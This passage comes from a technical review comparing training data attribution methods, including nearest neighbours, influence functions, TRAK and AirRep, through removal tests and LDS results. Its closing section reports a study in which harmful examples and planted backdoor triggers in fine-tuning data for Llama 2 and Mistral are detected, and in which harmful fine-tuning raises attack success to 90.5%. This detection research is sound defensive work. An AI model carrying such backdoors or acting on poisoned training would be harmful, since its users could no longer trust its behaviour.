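The objection matters more for some uses than others. Someone who contests a decision by a deployed k-NN model wants to know what that model would do without certain stored examples. If its owner removes those examples and keeps the embedding fixed, the prediction changes exactly as calculated. Removing them does much less for someone who wants all of their data's influence gone, because the embedding was also trained on that data.

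Yang, Jain and Wallace also used fixed features in their experiments, but took them from a language model not trained on the task. Deleting a task example then removes its whole effect, because the features never depended on it. A developer could build a k-NN model in the same way and know exactly how deleting a task example would change its predictions, but the model would probably be less accurate. Su and colleagues took embeddings from four larger language models that they had not trained on the tasks, and found that using them directly could make the wrapper models much less accurate.

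They solved that problem by fitting a logistic regression to the embeddings and measuring distance between its outputs. The objection then applies again, since the logistic regression learns from the task data. The outputs are scores for the possible labels, so neighbours are now examples with similar scores, and two hostile reviews with nothing else in common could be near-perfect neighbours.

### Layers, lengths and crowded distances

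Which training examples count as neighbours also depends on the layer that supplies the embedding. Deep k-NN searches every layer, while Su and colleagues report results only for the one just before the classifier. Training pushes this layer to separate the labels, so it may discard differences that are irrelevant to them. An earlier layer is more likely to match the misread review with others that begin "I expected to hate this", while a late layer is more likely to match it with any review that the network scores as equally hostile. Neighbours from a late layer are closer to what determines the network's output, but the developer may learn less from them about what in the review caused the error.

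With two classes, the network's final layer computes a score w · h + b from the embedding h and predicts from the sign, so only the component of h along w affects the prediction. A k-NN model using straight-line distance counts every direction equally, so it can disagree with the network. Suppose the network embeds each review as two numbers and predicts favourable whenever the first is positive. It classifies a query at (0.1, 0) as favourable. If the nearest training examples are unfavourable reviews at (−0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0), a k-NN model with k = 3 classifies the query as unfavourable.

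The network gives a neighbour the same label as the query if the two are close enough. The scores of two inputs at distance d differ by at most d times the length of w. If w has length 2 and the query's score is 3, every input less than 1.5 away gets the query's label. A neighbour farther away can lie on the other side of the boundary.

The developer must also choose whether to count an embedding's length when comparing examples. Suppose a query is at (3, 4) and two training examples are at (4, 3) and (6, 8). The example at (4, 3) is much nearer by straight-line distance, but (6, 8) is a perfect match by *cosine similarity*, which compares only directions. The two measures give the same ranking if the developer first rescales every embedding to length one. But rescaling discards the length, which the final layer uses. Doubling h doubles w · h, which usually makes the network more confident.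 Nothing about the network determines which measure is right.

These choices matter more in high dimensions, where the distances between points become more similar. If an embedding has p coordinates that vary independently and follow the normal distribution, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of √(2/p) times its average. That is 100% of the average for p = 2 and 4.4% for p = 1,024. When distances are this similar, a slight change to the embedding can reorder the neighbours.

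Trained embeddings are less crowded than this, because their coordinates are far from independent. In the DeBERTa embeddings of ToxiGen, Su and colleagues found almost half of the variation along a single direction, which was also the main one separating the two clusters. However, this direction probably does less to separate examples within a cluster, where most of a query's neighbours are. The neighbours' vote could then be very stable even if the neighbours themselves change. Su and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so their results don't show whether a second network trained in the same way would give the same neighbours.

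### Hubs

Nearly equal distances also produce *hubs*, training examples that appear among the neighbours of very many queries. An example near the middle of the data is slightly closer than average to everything else. This hardly matters when distances vary widely, but it is enough to make the example a hub when they are nearly equal.

With k = 5, the 940 ToxiGen test statements have 4,700 neighbours in total, counting repeats, so each of the 6,980 training statements is a neighbour of 0.67 test statements on average. A training statement that is a neighbour of 100 would be a hub. The k-NN model uses a hub's votes like any others, but the developer learns little from them about a particular query, since the hub is also a neighbour of many other queries. If the hub is mislabelled, it could also add a wrong vote to 100 predictions.

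Influence functions also tend to return the same examples for many queries, and these are outliers that the model fits badly. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires an influential example to be close to the query as well. This would remove outliers unrelated to the query, but a hub is close to many queries and could still meet the requirement.

A developer can easily find hubs by counting how often each training example appears as a neighbour. The developer can then compare an example's distance from the query with its usual distance from other queries, so that it no longer ranks highly just for being near everything. If the k-NN model is the one deployed, this changes its predictions as well as its explanations, and the developer has to measure its accuracy again. If k-NN is only used to explain a network, the developer can choose whichever distance gives the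 most convincing neighbours, and can't check that choice against the network's predictions because they don't depend on it.

### Similarity as a built-in feature of language models

Some recent language models come with a way to look up related training text. One is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. For each passage the model writes, the system retrieves the most similar training passages. In their August 2026 paper, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define this attribution as similarity in the model's own encoder, the part of the model that also feeds its predictions. They say that it doesn't measure causation, and they make no claim about what would happen if someone removed a passage and retrained the model.

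The claim that a network represents certain passages as similar to its input is much more modest than the claim that those passages produced the output, and it avoids most of the objections to k-NN. The similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representation instead of an outside measure.

The system they built does not fully meet that criterion. It indexes about 11 billion training passages using embeddings from a separate, much smaller model. To search the index, the system averages Steerling's internal vectors over a passage, then uses a small network to convert the result into the other model's embedding space. Madsen and colleagues trained this converter to reproduce the other model's embedding of the same passage. If it did so perfectly, the search would return the same results as giving the text directly to the other model, without using Steerling. The ranking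 therefore follows the other model's measure of similarity, and any influence from Steerling's own comes from the converter's errors.

The paper reports that when 1,000 passages taken from the index were used as searches, the passage itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the embeddings did little damage to the search. It doesn't test the converter, or whether Steerling treats the retrieved passages as similar. The paper later calls the method a scalable proxy for influence, a stronger claim that would need evidence from retraining.

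*Prototypes* tie the lookup more closely to the prediction. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), a model called PRISM predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) by combining a few learned vectors, called prototypes, which each represent a neighbourhood of training data. A user can retrieve that neighbourhood to see what kind of text a prototype represents. Because the model computes its prediction from the prototypes, listing the ones it used is a faithful account of that computation. The model doesn't use the retrieved passages in the computation, and deleting one doesn't change its prototype until someone retrains the model. Scoring individual passages therefore still takes a separate calculation. *Prototype Language Models* reports that this calculation takes substantially less compute because of the way the prototypes organise the model.

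## Whether nearest neighbours predict the effect of removing data

A neighbour search may find twenty near-copies of the misread film review, but the developer has to delete them and retrain the network to learn whether it would read the review correctly without them. Researchers have run this kind of check many times on small networks, and their results for neighbour searches conflict. In some tests, an embedding search identified the important examples at least as well as a method that trains 10,000 networks, while in others it did little better than guessing. The results differ partly because the tests measure different things.

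### Two tests that retrain the network

In a *removal test*, researchers delete the training examples with the highest scores for one query, train a new network on the rest, and see whether it still gets the query right. The better the scoring method, the fewer deletions it takes to make the network get the query wrong. Retraining changes the whole network, including the embedding, which stays fixed in the search for a k-NN flip set.

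Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) in *TRAK*. It tests the attribution scores of all the training examples together. To compute it for one query, they train networks on random subsets of the training data and record each network's output for that query. They forecast each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that network's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between forecasts and outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They used 100 random halves of the training data, trained five networks on each half and averaged the five outputs. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries.

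Suppose the training set has four reviews and the query is favourable. Reviews 1, 2 and 3 are favourable, with similarities to the query of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Review 4 is unfavourable, with a similarity of 0.9. The table lists each possible half of the training set with an invented output for a model trained on that half, where a higher number means more confidence in the correct label. In the last column, review 4 counts as −0.9 because its label differs from the query's.

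| Training set | Output after training | Sum of similarities | Sum of signed similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.3 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The unsigned similarities rank the pair 1 and 4 first, but its output ranks fourth. The squared differences between each pair's two ranks add up to 46, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 46)/(6 × 35) = −0.31. The signed similarities swap only two pairs and have an LDS of 0.94.

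A removal test can hide this fault. If the researchers delete only favourable reviews, they never use the score of review 4, and the unsigned similarities rank those reviews in the sensible order 1, 2, 3.

The tests can also disagree for a reason unrelated to labels. Suppose a query's output is a sum of effects from 50,000 training examples. Fifty near-copies of the query add 1 each, and every other example adds or subtracts 0.1. A method that scores the fifty copies correctly and everything else as zero is perfect for choosing fifty examples to delete. But across random halves of the data, the small effects account for ten times as much variance as the copies do, so the method's LDS is only about 0.3. A method that scores the small effects correctly and the copies as zero would have an LDS of about 0.95, but deleting its top fifty examples would lower the output by 5, compared with 50 for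 deleting the copies.

### Deleting the nearest images

The best result for neighbours comes from Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. They argue that the removal test shows how useful attribution scores are for debugging better than the LDS does, because it removes examples chosen for one query. That seems right for someone who wants to fix one mistake by deleting a few dozen reviews.

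To compute the embeddings, they trained a network separate from the classifier under test, using the CIFAR-10 photographs and MoCo, which learns from images without their labels. For each query, they ranked only the training images in the query's class. They also replaced straight-line distance with an *exemplar support vector machine*, a linear classifier fitted to separate the query's embedding from those of all the training images in its class. The nearest images are those this classifier separates least well from the query, so the ranking depends mostly on whatever makes the query unusual for its class.

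They then took 100 CIFAR-10 queries, deleted the top-ranked training images for each, and trained new ResNet-9 classifiers to see whether the average run got the query wrong. They searched for the smallest number of deletions that caused this error, up to 1,280, by repeatedly narrowing the range. They compared the neighbours with TRAK's compressed gradients and with *datamodels*, which fit a linear formula to the outputs of thousands of networks trained on random halves of the data and use its weights as scores.

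| Method | Networks trained | Queries flipped by fewer than 500 deletions | Queries flipped by up to 1,280 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 1 | 23% | 55% |
| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks did better than the neighbours. Still, one network trained without labels was enough to match or beat 10,000 classifiers.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so deleting 1,280 removes about a quarter of the query's class. Some predictions may have changed because the class had fewer images, regardless of which ones were deleted. That can't be the whole explanation, since deleting the same number of images chosen by TRAK changed the prediction for only half as many queries.

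Singla and colleagues also tried relabelling images instead of deleting them, giving each chosen image the class that the network ranked second for the query. Relabelling fewer than 30 neighbours flipped the prediction for 47% of queries, compared with 50% for datamodels from 300,000 networks and 20% for TRAK with 100 networks. Relabelling an image pushes the prediction towards the wrong class as well as removing support for the right one, so it isn't surprising that it took far fewer changes than deletion.

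Singla and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method also did well on ImageNet. They tested it on 30 queries that ResNet-18 classifiers usually got right. Deleting fewer than 16 training images was enough to get 4 of the queries misclassified, and deleting fewer than 130, about a tenth of a class, was enough for 16 of them. TRAK needed many more deletions, but Singla and colleagues could run it with only four networks, because its stored gradients already took up 160 GB, more than ImageNet itself.

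The choice of embedding mattered a good deal. Embeddings from three label-free methods did better than those from a classifier trained on the labels, but those from a fourth, DINO, did not. A likely reason is that training on labels pulls all the images of a class together and so discards the differences needed to rank them. Including every class in the ranking also made the results worse, because a near neighbour from another class usually weakens the correct prediction, and deleting it does not help to overturn that prediction. For queries that needed fewer than 200 deletions, ranking images by the cosine between their gradients and the query's worked better than ranking by nearest neighbours, so a developer who wants a short list may do better with gradients.

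Singla and colleagues compared these options on the removal test itself, again with 100 CIFAR-10 images, so their CIFAR-10 results may slightly overstate how well the final version performs. The ImageNet results are a fairer test of the method, though they compare it with a weak alternative.

Nearest-neighbour scores don't use the classifier, so they also apply unchanged to a different one. Singla and colleagues reused each method's scores on MobileNetV2, another kind of image network. Neighbours beat TRAK with 100 networks and datamodels from 50,000, both computed for ResNet-9, but datamodels from 300,000 networks remained ahead. So neighbours capture much of what any image classifier would learn from the data, while the best scores also capture something about how these networks learn.

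Nearest neighbours did much worse when Park and colleagues ran a removal test on CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted 400 training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, then retrained the model ten times and averaged the results. Deleting the pairs that TRAK ranked highest lowered the normalised similarity between the target image and its caption by 0.36. Deleting the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own embedding lowered it by 0.11, and deleting those ranked highest by TracIn had no significant effect.

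CLIP's training may explain the difference. It moves each photograph's embedding towards its own caption's and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. A similar pair can therefore help or hinder the model in learning the target. One target's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. The pairs have no class labels, so the developer can't filter out such neighbours with the same-class rule that worked well for Singla and colleagues.

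### What the LDS requires beyond similarity

Park and colleagues' 2023 LDS results are much less favourable to simple methods. In the table, QNLI is a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.271 | 0.416 | 0.188 |
| Datamodels | 0.199 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Influence functions | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.037 |
| TracIn | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.008 |

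TRAK used 20 networks on CIFAR-10, 10 on QNLI and 100 on ImageNet. The datamodels used between 5,000 and 30,000 networks, and they improve with more. The influence functions used only the last layer's gradients, because the calculation diverged or ran out of memory when Park and colleagues included other layers. Their low scores therefore apply only to this early implementation, not to influence functions in general.

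Park and colleagues show representation similarity on their charts instead of in this table, and they count it among the methods that cannot make meaningful predictions. It did badly even though they multiplied each similarity by +1 if the labels matched and −1 if they didn't, so missing labels don't explain the result. The sign corrects for a flaw in unsigned similarity, which treats a near neighbour with the wrong label as support for the right one. That flaw was enough to make the LDS negative in the four-review example.

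Signed similarity may fall short because it ignores the network's error on each training example. It scores a close match just as highly when the network already fits that example perfectly, whereas the influence formula for a network's last layer multiplies similarity by the error. Tsai and colleagues correct this by weighting embedding similarity by the error.

Signed scores have a further problem if the embedding's entries are never negative, as is common in image networks. Every image from the query's class then gets a positive score, and every other image gets a negative or zero score. Adding up these scores over a random half of the data comes close to counting how many images of the query's class it contains. The inverse Hessian in influence functions corrects this, as it did for Koh and Liang's handwritten 7s.

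Singla and colleagues' same-class rule also corrects for labels, but it helps less with the LDS than with the removal test. It gives no score to nine-tenths of the images in CIFAR-10, and predicting the outcome for a random half of the data requires a score for every image.

The scores are also low partly because the test is noisy, since averaging five networks per subset removes only some of the variation between training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares the variance between training runs with the variance caused by the choice of subset. The ratio is 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for a small language model. By the paper's formula, noise shrinks the correlation by a factor of √(1 + ratio/R) when R runs are averaged. With R = 5, even perfect predictions would score only about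 0.76 on CIFAR-10. If Park and colleagues' networks were about as noisy, TRAK's score of 0.271 would be roughly 0.35 without the noise.

The noise shrinks every method's score by the same factor for a given query, so it doesn't explain why similarity ranks below TRAK, but it does make comparisons between data sets unreliable. Vary and colleagues correct for it by training at least two networks on each subset, estimating the noise from the differences between them, and subtracting it. This can reproduce the usual five-run score with a fifth to a half as many training runs.

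Ilyas and Engstrom report far higher numbers for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. Its LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. These scores aren't directly comparable with TRAK's 0.271, because Ilyas and Engstrom deleted 1% of the data at a time instead of half. They also fixed the starting parameters and data order, so retraining added no noise. These easier conditions can't account for the whole gap, because the existing methods they tested under the same conditions reached only 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The effect of small random deletions is therefore almost entirely predictable, but most attribution methods fail to predict most of it.

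### Learning the distance from retrained models

If an ordinary embedding doesn't capture how training data affects a model, one can train an embedding to predict that effect. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with a method called AirRep.

They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10,000 times, each time on a different random set of 1,000 examples, and measured the model's loss on held-out examples after each run. They could then compare any two training sets drawn from the same pool and see which had helped more with a particular held-out example. Next, they trained a text encoder so that its similarity scores would rank the sets in the same order. They ignored pairs of sets with nearly equal losses, because training noise could easily have decided which loss was lower.

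Most methods score a group of examples by adding up the individual scores, but AirRep takes a weighted average that gives exponentially more weight to scores further from zero. Suppose three training examples score 3, 1 and −2 against the query. Their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the group scores 1.6. Adding nineteen more copies of the top example raises the sum of the scores from 2 to 59, but raises AirRep's group score only to 2.9. Redundant copies therefore add little to AirRep's score, and they tend to have little effect in retraining too.

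Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four collections of training data for chat and instruction-following, and did not train it on the test data. They compared it with GTE-Small, the ordinary text embedding they built it from, and with LoGra, which approximates influence functions using compressed gradients. The LDS is again a correlation.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
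|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

The ordinary embedding is useless on three of the four collections. On the fourth, SafeRLHF, it matches LoGra, probably because the responses there are either safe or unsafe and a text embedding can capture that difference. The language model's own last-layer embeddings did even worse overall, averaging 0.039, so taking the embedding from another model is not the only reason untuned similarity does poorly.

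AirRep stores 1/48 as much data per example as the larger version of LoGra and scores higher on every dataset, though the difference on Tulu is negligible. The learned distance accounts for only part of that lead. When Sun and colleagues trained the encoder but averaged the scores with equal weights, the LDS was 0.198, just above LoGra's 0.185. The rest of the lead came from training the encoder together with the weighted average. Adding such weights to LoGra or GTE-Small helped only marginally.

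The encoder takes only text as input, so it gives the same scores whichever language model the developer is studying. Sun and colleagues used the version trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to predict the behaviour of models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it did about as well as the best gradient methods. All of these results come from fine-tuning on small datasets and may not carry over to pretraining, where each example is one among billions.

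### The sources of a generated picture

Retraining is even less practical for text-to-image models, which learn from billions of pictures. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) avoids retraining by fine-tuning a trained model on a chosen picture and generating new images from the result. The chosen picture must have influenced those images, so an attribution method can be tested on whether it finds that picture in a large collection.

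Ordinary image embeddings score well above chance on this test, but *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* notes that visual similarity is not the same as influence. The paper therefore trains a linear layer on top of an existing embedding, which moves each chosen picture closer to the images it influenced and away from unrelated ones.

The gain from this kind of tuning is modest. *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) reports how often the right pictures appear among the top five results, averaged over eight tests. A MoCo embedding scored 0.308 before tuning on known answers and 0.347 after. An untuned DINO embedding scored 0.345, so switching from MoCo to DINO helped almost as much as tuning MoCo.

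These tests also make the problem easier than it is in practice, because a picture the model has just been tuned on probably affects it much more than one it saw among billions. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* returns to the definition based on removal, where pictures are influential if a model retrained without them could no longer produce the output. It approximates retraining by making the trained model unlearn the generated image, raising the loss on that image while protecting unrelated concepts.

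Running an unlearning method for every query is slow. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) therefore trains an embedding to reproduce the method's results, so that each query needs only a nearest-neighbour search. However, the embedding can also reproduce the method's mistakes.

### Cost at each stage

Some of these methods do most of their computation before the first query and others do it all afterwards, so comparing them by a single running time is misleading. The table shows when each method does its computation. The figures for nearest neighbours, datamodels and TRAK come from Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, and the 512 listed for nearest neighbours is the standard embedding size of a ResNet-18.

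| Method | Preparing the data | Storage | Each new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Train or download one network and embed every example | 512 numbers per example | Embed the query, fit a linear classifier and rank its class |
| TRAK | Train 10 to 100 networks and compute every example's gradient in each | 20,480 numbers per example for each network | One gradient per network |
| Datamodels | Train 10,000 to 300,000 networks | All the networks | Run every network and fit a regression |
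| LoGra | Compute every example's gradient in an existing model | 18,432 numbers per example | One gradient |
| AirRep | Run 10,000 short fine-tunings, train an encoder and embed every example | 384 numbers per example | Embed the query |
| MAGIC | Nothing beyond the original training | A few saved states of the network | Three to five times the compute of training |

For each network it uses, TRAK stores 40 times as much per image as the neighbour search does, so with 20 networks it stores 800 times as much. Park and colleagues reduced the training needed, but not the storage, by taking 100 checkpoints from five training runs instead of training 100 separate networks. This lowered TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 from 0.355 to 0.329.

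The time spent training AirRep is worthwhile only for large collections. Sun and colleagues compared a version trained on about 100,000 examples with the smaller, 1,152-number version of LoGra, which was about as accurate. Including AirRep's training, both methods took 5.6 hours on one A100 chip to process about 475,000 examples. In 24 hours, AirRep could process over 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million. A developer with 20,000 film reviews would finish sooner with LoGra, unless an encoder that someone else has trained works well enough on reviews.

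MAGIC may be well worth running for one important query on a small network, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of queries, while a neighbour search takes little extra computation for each new one.

AirRep's lookup is simple, since it compares short vectors and returns the best matches, but its distance is a forecast fitted to 10,000 training runs. Its neighbours need not look alike to a person, and nobody can check by hand why one of them came first. It is better to treat AirRep as a fast competitor to influence functions, and to keep an untuned embedding as the simple baseline. Singla and colleagues' method falls in between. It needs labels and a small classifier for each query, but no results from retraining the model under study.

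A method that needs more compute should have to beat the strongest low-compute similarity baseline on the task it is meant for. For deleting images, that baseline is a same-class search in a good embedding learned without labels, with random deletions from the same class as a control. For the LDS, it is a similarity measure that includes the sign of the label and the size of the training error. Unsigned distances in the classifier's own last layer are easy to beat, so beating them is little evidence that thousands of extra training runs were worth the money.

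## Whether neighbours and influence functions pick the same examples

A neighbour search and an influence method can do equally well in a removal test without selecting the same training examples. Suppose a hundred reviews support a prediction and deleting any fifty of them overturns it. The two methods could each return fifty reviews with none in common, and both would pass. This difference hardly matters to a developer who only wants to change the prediction, but a developer who reads the reviews to learn what went wrong could draw different conclusions from the two lists.

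Nearest neighbours and influence functions are likely to pick different examples. In a network's last layer, an influence score is roughly the embedding similarity multiplied by the error on the training example, so the two rankings differ when the network fits some training examples much worse than others.

### Twelve methods on the same documents

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with each other, without asking which was right. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five data sets: general instructions, mathematics, code, questions about a passage, and facts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

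| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw gradients; gradients scaled to length one; gradients adjusted as the Adam optimiser adjusts them; gradients multiplied by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| The model's own vectors | Final-layer vector of the last token; average of the final-layer vectors; summary of attention patterns |
| External embeddings | Two separate text-embedding models |
| Shared words | BM25; TF-IDF; Jaccard similarity |

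BM25 is a standard search formula. It ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement in three ways. To compare representations, they computed a table of similarities between every pair of documents under each method, then took the cosine similarity between two methods' tables after centring. This score is 1 if both methods treat the same documents as alike. To compare rankings, they calculated the rank correlation between two methods' scores for each query and averaged the results. To compare decisions on pairs, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents per query and fitted a logistic regression on 80% of them. The regression uses the difference in one method's scores to predict which document the other method ranks higher. They measured its accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right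 half the time.

Methods from the same family mostly had similar representations. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only within families, and across families it exceeded 0.65 only between external embeddings and shared words. The rankings agreed much less. Only the external embedding models produced rankings that clearly agreed with each other, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. A developer who replaces a gradient method with a neighbour search can therefore expect a different ranking.

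These groupings were fairly stable across models and data sets, but methods in the same family did not always agree. On general instructions, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients had a pairwise accuracy of only 0.56.

The rankings from gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method were barely correlated, yet the pairwise predictions between them were accurate. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can disagree on a whole ranking but agree on which of two documents matters more. This can't be right for a single query, because a ranking consists of its pairwise decisions. Kendall's rank correlation, one of their measures, is the share of pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

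A more likely explanation is that the regression can learn to reverse a method's scores. Suppose two methods rank the documents identically for half the queries and in opposite orders for the other half. Their average rank correlation is zero, but the regression learns the right direction for each query and predicts every pair correctly. For one query, an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't make one method a safe substitute for another, unless the developer knows when to reverse the scores.

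In 60 comparisons, Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that four of the methods ranked closest. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradient and embedding neighbours more often shared a structure or a type of answer. Some gradient and embedding neighbourhoods mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

Schoenegger and Roth did not delete any documents and retrain, so their results don't show which method is right when two disagree. They also used a random sample of 1,000 documents, most of which have little to do with a given query, so a correlation over all of them largely compares the order of irrelevant documents. One of their measures gives more weight to the top of the list, and it showed the same lack of agreement. But a developer would search the whole training set, where the top ten may include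 near-copies of the query that several methods would find.

### Different lists with similar effects

Earlier work on smaller models found more agreement. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to classify 6,920 sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and, separately, to judge whether one sentence implies another, using 10,000 training pairs. For 100 queries and 500 training examples, embedding similarity correlated modestly with gradient methods.

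They then took 50 queries, deleted the top examples for each, retrained the model, and recorded how much the probability of the original prediction changed. The gradient methods used only the last layer.

| Examples chosen by | Film reviews, 50 deleted | Film reviews, 500 deleted | Sentence pairs, 50 deleted | Sentence pairs, 500 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
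| Embedding distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Embedding cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

On film reviews, deleting the 500 nearest sentences had almost the same effect as deleting the 500 with the highest influence scores, even though the methods' rankings were only modestly correlated. This is probably because many sentences can support the same prediction. On sentence pairs, neighbours did better with 50 deletions, while gradients did better with 500. Results for random deletions had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so several of the differences at 50 deletions could be noise.

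The neighbour search took far less computation than influence functions. On a 2015 graphics chip, influence functions over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per query, or six days for all 1,821 test sentences. The neighbour search took about 0.2 seconds for all of them. Restricting influence functions to the last layer reduced their time to under a hundredth of a second per query and hardly changed the ranking.

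### Tests that ask for a similar example

Retraining takes so much computation that many studies use a quicker test, deciding in advance which training examples a good method should find. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two such tests as minimal requirements. One, the *identical class test*, requires the top training example to have the same class as the prediction. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes that with C equally common classes, random scores would pass one time in C.

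The *identical subclass test* is stricter. For example, researchers merge the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles and train a network on the merged labels. If the network correctly classifies a photograph of a cat as an animal, the training example that the attribution method ranks highest must also be a cat. Hanawa and colleagues argue that it would be nonsensical to tell a user that a cat is an animal because a similar image, a frog, was also an animal.

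That is a sensible requirement for an explanation that a person will read, but it doesn't test influence. The network never received the labels "cat" and "frog", and a photograph of a frog may have moved the boundary between animals and vehicles more than any photograph of a cat did. The class test has the same weakness. The dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would fail this test if they ranked first, even if retraining confirmed their effect. A neighbour search restricted to the predicted class always passes, whatever the network has learned.

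Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a simpler test. They used each training sentence as the query and checked whether a method returned that same sentence first. On film reviews, embedding distance always succeeded, because a sentence's distance to itself is zero. Influence functions succeeded in 0.01% of cases, or about one sentence in the training set, because a few sentences with very large gradients ranked first for every query.

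The test mainly separates methods that correct for vector length from those that don't, rather than embeddings from gradients. Influence functions found the right sentence 95.8% of the time when divided by the length of the gradients, a correction *RelatIF* proposed. The dot product of embeddings, which favours long vectors, found it 0.73% of the time.

We can learn more about a model's reasons by testing on a known fault. Models like BERT often conclude that one sentence implies another because the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took queries on which BERT made this mistake and measured the word overlap within each of the top ten training pairs. The average overlap was 0.57 for the nearest neighbours in BERT's own embedding, 0.56 for the length-corrected influence functions, 0.44 for ordinary influence functions and 0.40 for random pairs. Neighbours from a separate embedding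 model scored only 0.41, so the similarity had to be measured with the model that made the mistake.

### Finding harmful examples in a fine-tuning set

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, ran this kind of test on larger language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, both with about seven billion parameters, and counted a method as correct when its top training example belonged to the same category as the query. The categories included harmful requests, emotions, and *backdoor triggers*, phrases planted in the training data to set off harmful behaviour. DataInf and LiSSA in the table are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian. The figures are the percentages of queries each method got correct for Llama 2.

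| Category to match | Embedding similarity | Gradients, no Hessian | LiSSA | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (20 of 250 examples) | 97.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| One of 5 emotions | 88.5 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 |
| One of 10 changes to a sentence | 100 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 |
| One of 10 kinds of arithmetic | 100 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| One of 5 backdoor triggers | 100 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 |

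For harmful data, an example's category is a reasonable stand-in for its influence. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 0.24% of the time before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples, and 90.5% after fine-tuning on a mix of harmless and harmful examples, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change. DataInf therefore almost certainly failed when it ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential for a response that gave instructions for insider trading.

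The emotion test is less convincing, because a sentence labelled as joy can help a model to recognise sadness. To check whether the chosen examples were useful, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on them alone. For emotions and sentence changes, the examples chosen by embedding similarity produced better models. This is evidence that they make good training data, but it doesn't show that removing them from the full set would change the original model most.

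Embedding similarity was also much better at finding one harmful example than at finding them all. For Mistral, the top-ranked example was harmful for 96% of queries, but the top 20 contained only 16.1% of the 20 harmful examples, or about three, compared with 8% for random choice. Deleting those 20 would leave most of the harmful data in place.

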